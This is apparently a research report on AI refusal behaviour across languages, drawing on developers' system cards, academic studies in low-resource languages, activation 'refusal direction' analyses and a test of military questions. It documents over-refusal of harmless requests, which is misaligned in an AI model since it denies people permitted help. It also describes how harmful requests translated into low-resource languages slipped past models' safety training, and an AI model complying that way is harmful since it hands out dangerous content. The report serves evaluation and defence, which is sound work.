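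Two model judges' grades differed from human grades on 15% to 41% of tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Agents' actions are harder to grade than chat answers. The organisers had also started hiding the models' grades from the human graders, which may explain some of the increase in disagreement.

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise by October 2026. That year, Singapore ran a multilingual challenge on data leaks with participants from 14 Asian countries, but IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) lists the network only as an observer. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, issued a guide to automated testing in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly excludes refusal testing.

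## Developers' figures for frontier models

Developers test refusals in their commercial models and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, gives separate figures for English, Arabic, Mandarin Chinese, French, Hindi, Korean and Russian.

### Opus 4.6 in seven languages

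The prompts covered 15 sensitive topics. Some clearly broke Anthropic's rules, and others were harmless requests on the same topics. For harmful requests, English had the lowest rate of harmless responses, at 99.11%, while the other six languages ranged from 99.61% to 99.87%. Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests less often in English than in most of the other languages. It refused 0.37% of them in English, 1.09% in Arabic, 1.06% in Hindi and 0.82% in Korean.

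Rates this small are easier to compare as counts, so the table gives the expected number of errors per 10,000 requests of each kind.

| Language | Harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests | Refusals per 10,000 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 89 | 37 |
| Arabic | 13 | 109 |
| Hindi | 22 | 106 |
| Korean | 28 | 82 |
| Mandarin | 36 | 56 |
| French | 28 | 54 |
| Russian | 39 | 35 |

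Someone working in Arabic could therefore expect a needless refusal in only about one request in 92, though that is about three times the rate in English. Everyday use would probably produce fewer, since all of these requests touched on sensitive topics.

In Arabic, Hindi and Korean, the model looks more cautious than in English with both harmful and harmless requests. In Arabic, it gave 76 fewer harmful answers and 72 more needless refusals than in English. Anthropic also suggests that the model strikes a slightly different balance in some languages. That doesn't explain the Russian results, where the model gave fewer harmful answers than in English without refusing more harmless requests.

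The card includes three older Claude models, all of which refused harmless requests least often in English. Opus 4.5 had the widest gap, refusing 0.22% of them in English and 1.49% in Hindi. On harmful requests, English was the worst language for Opus 4.5, as it was for Opus 4.6, but the best for Sonnet 4.5, which responded harmlessly to 98.60% of them in English and 97.09% in Korean.

### How much could be chance

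The card gives error bars for the pooled figures but omits them for single languages. Across all seven languages, Opus 4.6 refused 0.68% of harmless requests, plus or minus 0.07 points. One language has about a seventh of the data, so its margin should be roughly √7, or 2.6, times as wide. (This assumes that each language had the same number of prompts, which fits the figures, since the pooled rate equals the plain average of the seven.)

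On that basis, the gap between Arabic and English is 0.72 points, with a margin of error of about 0.27. The Hindi and Korean gaps are also larger than their margins. The French and Mandarin gaps, 0.17 and 0.19 points, are within their margins, so chance could explain them. On harmful requests, even the smallest gap from English, 0.50 points in Russian, is about twice its margin.

The true margins are probably wider, because the answers are not independent. Anthropic ran the tests both with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer before answering, and the model is likely to refuse the same prompts in both modes. If half of Anthropic's 6,000 handwritten prompts were harmless and it ran all of those in every language, the English rate would come from about 11 refused prompts and the Arabic rate from about 33. A few bad translations could then account for much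 of the difference. The older models' results don't rule this out, because a bad translation would have affected them too.

Error bars also leave out grading mistakes. If a grader mistook 0.7% of good Arabic answers for refusals and made no such mistakes in English, that alone would produce the gap. Errors of that size are plausible, given how often the model judge and the human graders disagreed in the government exercise.

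### The effect of the system prompt

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers the same seven languages, but its main tables combine their results. The tables instead compare the model that developers access through the API, with no system prompt, to the consumer app, Claude.ai, with a near-final version of its system prompt.

| Model | Harmless response rate, bare model | Harmless response rate, app | Over-refusal, bare model | Over-refusal, app |
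|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

All four models gave fewer harmful answers in the app than outside it, but they also refused more harmless requests. The comparison is clearest for Fable 5.1 because it always used extended thinking, while some of the other models' results outside the app mix answers with and without it.

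Moving Fable 5.1 to the app reduced harmful answers by 486 per 10,000 harmful requests and increased refusals by 34 per 10,000 harmless ones. For Opus 4.6, the largest gaps between languages were 76 harmful answers and 74 needless refusals per 10,000. The move to the app therefore changed harmful answers about six times as much as language did, but needless refusals only about half as much. These ratios are rough because they compare different models, and the prompts changed between the two cards. They also depend on the model chosen. Sonnet 5's needless refusals rose by 95 per 10,000 in the app, more than the largest gap between languages for Opus 4.6.

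Fable 5.1's rate of 94.67% was almost two points below that of Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for an injection, then described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic graded strictly and counted many such answers as harmful because of the practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use. The model therefore did not simply comply with the other 5% of harmful requests.

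One of the safety instructions in the app's system prompt deals with drugs, the topic where the model did worst, so some of the improvement comes from that instruction. A headquarters that used the programming interface would have to write its own system prompt. That prompt could have a larger or smaller effect on military requests, or the opposite effect if it told the model that questions about weapons were legitimate. This is an inference, because Anthropic tested only its own prompt.

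### What pooled figures can show

In Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5, the bare model refused 0.09% of harmless requests, pooled across seven languages. If the languages count equally, the Arabic rate would be at most seven times that, or 0.63%, even if every refusal had been in Arabic. That is well below the 1.09% for Opus 4.6, so needless refusals in Arabic almost certainly became rarer between the two models, at least on prompts of this kind.

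The limit is less useful for Fable 5.1 in the app. Its average of 0.34% could come from similar rates in all seven languages, or from 2.4% in one and zero in the other six. The latter is unlikely but cannot be ruled out from a pooled table.

The bare Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests in any language, but the sample may have been too small to rule out a slight language gap in over-refusal. The error bar on its harmless response rate is ±0.73 points, compared with ±0.16 for Opus 5, which suggests that Anthropic collected only about a fifteenth as many answers from Fable 5.1. If the same was true of the harmless requests, there may have been about 500 answers per language. Zero refusals in 500 answers is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 0.6%.

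Figures for the same model can also change from one card to the next. The July card gives Fable 5 a harmless response rate of 98.51% in the app, but the September card gives 99.54%. That difference is larger than any language gap for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of its tests. But Fable 5's results without a system prompt were identical in the two cards, so a revised system prompt may explain the difference better.

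The figures also depend on which topics are tested. *Section 8*, which summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, reports minimal differences between the seven languages. But the model failed on more than 25% of prompts about illegal drugs, a category Anthropic had just added.

### Classifiers outside the tables

Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 without its production safeguard classifiers. Outside testers who ran Fable 5 with the classifiers on saw far more refusals than the system card's figures would suggest. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. The software flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and passed them to an older model partway through. It recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so someone reading only the answer would have missed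 it. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

These rates are not comparable with the over-refusal figures, because the benchmarks contain many technical questions that the classifiers were built to catch. But they show that the classifiers' effect can be far larger than the differences between languages in the February card. None of the figures is broken down by language, so it is unknown whether the classifiers fire more often in some languages than in others.

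Anthropic can also change the classifiers without retraining the model. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August but kept blocking risky work in virology and toxicology. A question about the symptoms of nerve agent exposure falls within toxicology, so a medic who asked one might still meet a block in any language. A headquarters that had measured refusals in July would have needed to repeat its biology tests after the change.

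### Easy prompts and few languages

Anthropic describes the standard prompts as nearly saturated, meaning that recent models get almost all of them right, which leaves few errors to compare. It therefore generated a harder set of 140,000 prompts. The purpose of the harmful requests was harder to detect, and the harmless ones included long justifications or an academic setting. Anthropic ran this set only in English.

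Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of the harder harmless requests, compared with 0.04% of the standard ones in English. In one of the harder requests, a medical student preparing a presentation asked for common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 treated the detailed background as a possible attempt to seem legitimate and declined. Opus 4.6 answered and included the signs of nerve agent poisoning. The request is close to the medic's question in the Latvian example, and shows that framing can also lead a model to refuse a harmless request in English. Any additional effect of language is unknown, and a test on which a model almost never refuses would be unlikely to reveal it.

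Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04% of the harder harmless requests, a lower rate than in the standard test. Anthropic says this is probably because the harder set was only in English and left out a new category on high-yield explosives, where the model was more cautious than elsewhere. Language can explain only part of the drop, because Opus 4.6 refused 0.37% of the standard harmless requests in English. If explosives account for much of the rest, needless refusals could be more common in mine clearance or ammunition storage than the overall rate suggests, but this is a guess because the card gives no separate figure for explosives.

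The February language tables also cover only single requests, which can make a model look safer than longer conversations do. On child safety, the bare Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.90% of single harmful requests. It behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 84% of the longer conversations, in which a simulated user tried to steer it towards harm. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. When staff work on a document with an assistant for an hour, their use is closer to the longer conversations than to the single requests.

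Of the seven languages, only English and French are national languages of NATO members. Arabic, Russian, Mandarin and Korean matter more to analysts who read foreign material. But the tests put the request itself in the foreign language, and an analyst might ask in English about a Russian document. In its February 2026 card for Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic began reporting how accurately a model answers in several low-resource languages. Those figures measure ability, not refusals. Academic groups have tested refusals in many more languages than Anthropic has.

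Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, on topics from its own usage policy. The cards describe no military requests in these tests. The harmless prompts about explosives or chemical weapons may come close, but an answer can be suitable for the public without being useful to an ammunition officer.

### Gaps in what developers disclose

The February figures describe Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Anthropic's September card for Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. Its harmless response rate was slightly below that of Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a further upgrade on 9 November. A language gap measured on Opus 4.6 may be larger, smaller or absent in these newer models.

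Claude is also not among the models publicly named in the military deployments described earlier. Anthropic's figures are a poor substitute for tests of those models, because two developers' models can differ widely in the same language, as they did in Swahili in the government exercise.

Developers vary in how much they disclose. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. His comment was about the whole card, so it doesn't show how much testing OpenAI does by language. To compare Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral models fairly, a buyer would need to know how often each one refuses legitimate requests and how often it answers harmful ones in each language. Those rates would have to come from the same prompts, with the system prompt and classifiers that staff would use.

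## Experiments in lower-resource languages

Anthropic's near-parity covers seven widely spoken languages, all with far more training text than Hausa or Somali. Academic groups began testing low-resource languages, which have little training text, in 2023. Lemofouet and colleagues recount how researchers translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and gave them to GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-4 helped with most of the requests in these languages but refused most of those in high-resource languages.

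Studies in 2024 found similar gaps in GPT-4's contemporaries. In one, harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. In another, which *PowerBench* cites, four models produced unsafe content more often in every other language tested than in English. People could get unsafe answers simply by asking in their own language, even if they weren't trying to get round the safety training.

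GPT-4 and its contemporaries are now obsolete. The 2026 experiments are more detailed, but many use small open-weight models from 2024. These models need little compute, and researchers can inspect their internal activations, which developers of closed models keep private.

### Refusal rates in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. The models were versions of Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use as training text. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource less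 than 0.1%.

| | High-resource (10 languages) | Medium-resource (7) | Low-resource (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused: Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Harmful requests refused: Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Harmful requests refused: Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Harmful requests refused: average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |
| Harmless requests refused: average | 1.1% | 1.7% | 9.8% |

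Refusal of harmful requests drops by 9 points between the high- and medium-resource groups and by another 35 points in the low-resource group (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The NATO languages in the test (English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish and Greek) are all in the high- and medium-resource groups. On this evidence, the largest gaps would affect work with partners outside the alliance. However, the test leaves out smaller NATO languages such as Latvian and Estonian. It also counts Polish as high-resource, whereas Krasnodębska and colleagues do not.

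Results for Bulgarian, another NATO language outside the 23, are reassuring. *Schützen* (2026) tested 15 models in Bulgarian and German, and almost all gave safe answers to more than 95% of the prompts. One exception was EuroLLM-9B, a model built for European languages, which gave no harmful answers in one category of risks specific to Germany but was weakest on topics specific to Bulgaria.

As in the government exercise, the choice of model mattered about as much as the language. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, more than Llama did in German (81.3%). Llama refused only 57.0% in Japanese and 50.5% in Korean, although both languages have plenty of text. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so whether a request was harmful made little difference to whether Qwen refused it.

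The models kept answering most harmless requests, as Aziz and colleagues stress, but over-refusal was still about nine times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Yoruba accounts for much of the increase. Without it, the low-resource average falls from 9.8% to 6.5%. Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba, and Gemma refused 30.4%. A Yoruba speaker using either model would have had weak protection from harmful answers as well as frequent refusals of ordinary questions.

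Over-refusal could be even higher on military subjects. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a general set of everyday instructions, so few of them would have looked dangerous. A medic's question about nerve agents looks much more like the harmful requests in the test. It is unknown whether the language gap would widen on such questions.

The exact percentages also depend on how the answers are graded. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, had earlier given the same Llama model the harmful requests in 14 of the 23 languages. They translated the answers into English before a different model graded them. By their count, Llama refused 75% of harmful requests in Japanese and 71% in Korean, 18 and 20 points more than Aziz and colleagues found. Differences in grading probably explain much of the gap. In both studies, Llama refused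 far fewer harmful requests in Yoruba (17% and 21%).

Aziz and colleagues also had people check 600 answers in low-resource languages. The model judge's labels matched the human labels on 92.5% of them, and most of its mistakes were answers wrongly counted as refusals. The true refusal rate in these languages is therefore probably a little below 43.9%.

### Requests that models neither refuse nor answer

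The models refused 43.9% of harmful requests, but some of their other answers may have been gibberish rather than help. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) counted unusable answers separately. It tested the same three models and Cohere's Aya-23-8B, giving each model 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Helped, English | Helped, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
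|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |

Across the four models, refusals fell from 379 of 400 in English to 97 of 400 in Somali, but answers that helped with the harmful request rose only from 21 to 30. Where the models stopped refusing, they mostly produced text that was incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. Only nine of the 30 harmful answers were coherent passages mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma, which also refused the most.

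Dahir then gave the models 50 harmless Somali requests. Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully, and the other three models answered at most 2% helpfully. Aya refused 34%. A Somali interpreter would have found all four models nearly useless, whatever their refusal rates. Gemma's results suggest that harmful answers could become more usable as models learn a language. Canada's institute expects the same of AI agents working in Farsi.

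Several features of the test could have exaggerated the gap. Dahir ran compressed versions of three of the models, and compression may impair a model's Somali more than its English. The English requests came from well-known test sets that the models may have seen in training, while the Somali translations were new. The same person translated the requests, checked the grades and graded the harmless set. A Claude model did most of the grading of the harmful set but declined to grade 34 of the 800 answers.

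In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) use the term "incidental non-assistance" for answers that fail to help with harm only because they are badly written or incomplete. They found many such answers in ten African languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) similarly examined harmful requests to which models responded without using a search tool. Only 22.2% of these Lao responses from the very small Qwen-2.5-3B were refusals. In the other 77.8%, the model either misunderstood the request or said that it could not read the language.

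Low refusal rates can also be harmless. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) reports that GPT-4o refused only 28.2% of safety prompts in Kazakh, but some of the prompts were written from the viewpoint of young people seeking help with school pressure or family problems, and refusing those would have been wrong. The test also had no English comparison and identified refusals by keyword search, which misses polite or indirect ones.

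### Larger and closed models

Models like those on GenAI.mil are much larger than the ones Dahir and Aziz tested, and the developers of these larger models do not release the parameters. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested one closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in four West African languages in January 2026. Gemini refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The language gap in Igala was −55 points.

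The design makes it hard to tell how much of that gap comes from language. The English requests were blunt, while the African-language versions placed the same aim in a cultural setting such as folklore or historical drama. Faruna considers language the main factor, but framing also affects refusals in English. There were only 14 requests per language, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala amounts to about three requests. The grading software also looked for English phrases such as "I can't", so it would have counted most refusals written in Yoruba as compliance unless they were shorter than 20 words.

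Azime and colleagues ran a wider test and found much smaller gaps in recent closed models. The ten languages were Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. The team generated harmful and harmless requests about the same local situations, and native speakers checked them. A model judge then gave each answer separate scores for how well it handled risk and for the quality of its language. A good answer to a harmless request also raises the safety score, so the score is not a refusal rate.

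| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (closed) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (open-weight) | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

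Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models behind the 43.9% average, scored 44 points lower on safety outside English. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 2 points lower and Gemini 3.6 Flash 5 points lower. Results from small open-weight models therefore don't reliably show how far refusals weaken in the best closed models. The two closed models dropped more on language quality than on safety, by 13 points for Luna and 24 for Gemini. For staff with legitimate questions in Hausa or Amharic, poor answers may be a bigger problem than wrong refusals.

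GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged Luna's answers, is from the same developer and may favour answers like its own. Luna's score is also an average across ten languages, so its result in one of them could be much worse than in the rest.

Model size alone does not remove the differences between languages. *Disentangling Language Effects* found that the newer Gemma-4-31B gave harmful direct answers to between 1.7% and 24.5% of harmful requests, depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo. Qwen-3.5-27B, a model of similar size, gave none. *IndicSafe* found that GPT-4o and Grok 3, both closed models, refused harmless prompts in South Asian languages least often, while Qwen and Llama models refused around 22% to 33% of them in most of the languages.

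Some studies find little or no effect of language. *PowerBench* cites a 2026 experiment in which language significantly affected harmful output in multi-turn conversations but not in single requests. If this result holds more widely, tests of single requests could miss some language gaps. *PowerBench* also cites a study in which refusals of harmless prompts did not differ clearly between English and African languages.

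Adapting an open-weight model to a language can make it safer in that language but less safe in others. Azime and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 4B and AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a version adapted to African languages. The adapted version's safety score rose from 36.0 to 50.6 in those languages but fell from 78.0 to 70.0 in English. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that training on a new language can weaken refusals even when the training text is harmless. An ally that adapted a model to its own language would therefore need to retest it in English too.

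Separate safeguard classifiers did not solve the problem in this test. Azime and colleagues tested how well several open ones sorted requests into safe and unsafe, and nearly half of the classifiers scored 53.1% or less on a combined measure of accuracy (the F1 score). Half of the requests were unsafe, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The Llama Guard classifiers and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests in African languages, while others tended to flag harmless ones. Adding such a classifier to NATO's AIDA could introduce another language gap.

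### Pashto, Dari, Somali and Ukrainian

Allied forces have worked with speakers of Pashto, Dari, Somali and Ukrainian, but no published 2026 test appears to measure how often a closed frontier model refuses requests in any of these languages. The closest evidence comes from related languages or other kinds of systems.

Dahir's Somali results come from four small open-weight models. *SITO* (2026) examines missed harm and false alarms in a commercial text-safety filter for Ukrainian, including Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. Such a filter's errors are weak evidence about the model behind it.

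Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, gave harmful requests in several languages to Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of them in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and 92.0% in Tajik. These rates count anything short of a refusal, including useless answers. In Belarusian, about 16% of the requests led to a harmful answer. Ukrainian is closely related to Belarusian and has much more text online, so the model would probably refuse more of the requests in Ukrainian, but this is a guess.

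Dari, Tajik and the Farsi of Iran are all varieties of Persian. Speakers of Tajik and Farsi can largely understand each other, yet the smaller Qwen model that Aziz and colleagues tested refused 67.0% of harmful requests in Persian, while Ivanova's larger one refused only 8.0% in Tajik. One likely reason for the gap is that Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet, so a model learns little about its written form from Farsi text. Dari shares Farsi's script and may be closer to the Persian figure. If so, responses in Dari would probably also include the indirect refusals that Vij and colleagues saw in Farsi, which their model judge often missed.

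None of the tested languages is as closely related to Pashto as some are to Dari. The results for Dari's relatives are no substitute for testing Pashto, even though people in Afghanistan use both Dari and Pashto.

### The refusal direction

Counting refusals cannot explain why they become rarer. To study the cause, researchers look at a model's activations, the long lists of numbers into which it converts a request at each layer of processing. They average the activations for a set of harmful requests, do the same for a set of harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result points from harmless towards harmful. Scaled to a length of 1, it is the refusal direction **v**:

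**v** = (**μ**_harmful − **μ**_harmless) / ‖**μ**_harmful − **μ**_harmless‖

A request *x* with activations **h**(*x*) then gets a score, its projection onto that direction:

*s*(*x*) = **h**(*x*) · **v**

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products. In English, a higher score goes with a higher chance of refusal.

As an invented example, suppose that activations consisted of only two numbers. Harmless English requests average (1, 2) and harmful ones (5, 5). Dividing the difference, (4, 3), by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction (0.8, 0.6), so a request at (*a*, *b*) scores 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*. Suppose too that the model refuses any request that scores more than 5. The table shows average requests in English and in two other languages, C and D.

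| Average request | Activations | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (5, 5) | 7.0 | Refusal |
| English, harmless | (1, 2) | 2.0 | Answer |
| Language C, harmful | (3, 3) | 4.2 | Answer |
| Language C, harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 | Answer |
| Language D, harmful | (1.5, 1) | 1.8 | Answer |
| Language D, harmless | (1, 2) | 2.0 | Answer |

The model answers the harmful request in both C and D, but for different reasons. In C, the harmful request scores three times as high as a harmless one, so the activations still distinguish them, but the score just falls short of 5. In D, the harmful request scores slightly lower than the harmless one, so activations along this direction don't mark it as harmful. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell the two cases apart.

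Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and real models have no exact cut-off. Researchers also usually compute the "refusal direction" from requests they have labelled harmful or harmless, not from requests the model refused or answered. The two groupings nearly coincide in English but not in Tajik, where the model answers most harmful requests, so the Tajik "refusal direction" may have little to do with refusing. Aziz and colleagues call theirs a harmfulness direction.

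### Whether the model still represents the harm

Language D illustrates one explanation for the fall in refusals, which is that the model no longer represents the harm clearly. Wang and colleagues proposed a version of this explanation in 2025. They used a silhouette score to measure how cleanly harmful and harmless requests separate in the model's activations. The score is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. Harmful requests that the model answered lay between the two groups, as if the model had not clearly classified them.

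Their own figures for Yoruba do not fit this explanation well. Llama separated harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same mismatch. Poor separation cannot be the whole cause, at least by this measure. Ivanova's results for the larger Qwen model support the explanation better. The separation score fell from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir, roughly in line with the refusal rates.

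Aziz and colleagues favour the other explanation, in which the model represents the harm but does not act on it, as in language C. They computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and used it to score requests in the other 13. They then measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The result was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. Harmful requests also scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model usually refuses.

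The researchers tested the idea further by strengthening the signal along this direction. Doing so restored many of the missing refusals, although low-resource languages needed a larger increase than high-resource ones. Some refusals were still missing, so low scores do not explain every failure.

This evidence rules out the strongest form of the first explanation, in which no trace of the harm remains. It is less clear whether the models recognise harm itself. The harmful requests came from safety tests and the harmless ones from everyday instructions, so the two sets differ in topic as well as intent. A direction that only separated weapons from recipes would do well on this test. A harder test would compare requests for how to make a nerve agent with requests for the symptoms it causes. The activations may also contain information that a researcher can read but the model does not use.

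*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that models encode the harm without acting on it, but reports a much weaker signal. The researchers tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and wrote a second version of each with local references. The researchers then calculated how much of the English signal survived in each language by dividing the difference between the average harmful and harmless scores by the same difference in English. In the invented example, this is (4.2 − 1.4) / (7 − 2), or 56%, for language C and −4% for language D.

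Less than 10% of the signal survived in most cases. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Several values were negative, including −7.4% for Amharic in Llama, meaning that harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones. Llama's refusal rates in the test by Aziz and colleagues fit this difference between the two languages, at 38.6% in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic. Qwen's rates fit less well. Almost none of the signal survived in either language, yet Qwen refused 22.9% of requests in Swahili and 4.4% in Amharic.

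A signal this weak looks more like language D than language C, so it is surprising that Oppong and colleagues think the models encode the harm. One reason they give is that the literal and localised versions of a question produced nearly identical patterns, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 on a scale where 1 is identical. But they measured both versions against the same harmless average, which raises the similarity, and two versions of a question can resemble each other without the model recognising either as harmful. A Mistral answer in fluent Swahili is better evidence, because it complied with a harmful request that the model had evidently understood.

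Oppong and colleagues also estimated that the models had about a 1% chance of producing a standard refusal. That is far below the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues found in Swahili and Amharic, but the questions were different. The estimate also covers only a fixed list of phrases, so it would miss refusals worded differently or written in another language, and these models often switched languages.

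The gap between the two studies' signals may come partly from their use of different layers and languages. Oppong and colleagues report their main results at layer 16 and use a direction from English alone. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer that most influenced refusals in each model (layer 10 in Llama) and combined ten languages. Models may also split words from low-resource languages into many fragments, which can distort the activations before any safety-related processing. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, especially for Amharic.

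Each of the two explanations may be right for some languages and models. Gemma in Swahili resembles language C, with a usable signal and fairly frequent refusals. Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests in Amharic at almost the same rate, which is harder to explain without some failure to understand. Fixing a weak signal might take only a small adjustment, while fixing missing understanding would take more training in the language. Neither explanation accounts for the many refusals of harmless requests in Yoruba, which fit better with the misunderstandings that Akinode and colleagues describe.

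### Whether one direction works in every language

Wang and colleagues called the refusal direction "universal" among languages in which a model refuses reliably. They found that a direction computed from English requests also controlled refusals in the other 13 languages they tested. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai worked almost as well. The directions were roughly parallel, which suggests that the models had learned one refusal mechanism shared across languages.

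Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that test. In October 2026 Ivanova extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and found that the transfer runs mostly one way. She estimated what share of refusals in one language depended on a direction computed from another. The English direction accounted for nearly all refusals in Belarusian and for more than 80% in Bashkir and Tajik. The Bashkir direction accounted for about 1% of refusals in English.

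Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik have little or no effect in any language, but by her own formula, the Tajik direction accounted for about 30% of refusals in English and 63% in Belarusian. It had no measurable effect in Tajik, but the model refused only about 46 of the 572 harmful requests in that language, so there was little to measure. The results come from a single model, and Ivanova checked the Tajik translations using her knowledge of Farsi.

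The two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues computed directions only from languages in which the models refused reliably, and Ivanova's results for English and Belarusian agree with theirs. When a model seldom refuses in a language, the difference between harmful and harmless requests may reflect topic or wording more than refusal. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at layers later than the one she used for the main test. A refusal signal may therefore exist in Bashkir but appear too late in processing to have its usual effect.

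All the activation studies described here used open-weight models, most with no more than 14 billion parameters. Nobody outside Google, OpenAI or xAI can repeat them on the closed models on GenAI.mil without the developer's help. NATO could repeat them on its own copies of Llama and Mistral Small, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its activations.

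## Tests on military, translation and intelligence tasks

Almost none of the requests in the language experiments came from military work. In March 2026 the company EdgeRunner AI published a test made up entirely of military requests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that soldiers might ask.

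### Refusals of military questions

US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without help from AI. They aimed for questions that were realistic, common and likely to make a model refuse.

Software first searched each answer for words that often appear in refusals, such as "sorry" or "I can't". If it found one, a model judge classified the answer. The categories included refusals, deflections (answers that stayed generic or changed the subject) and statements that the model lacked the information. The researchers counted blank answers separately because these probably came from safeguard classifiers, which are easier to change than the model itself.

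| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank | Lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3% | 42.7% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
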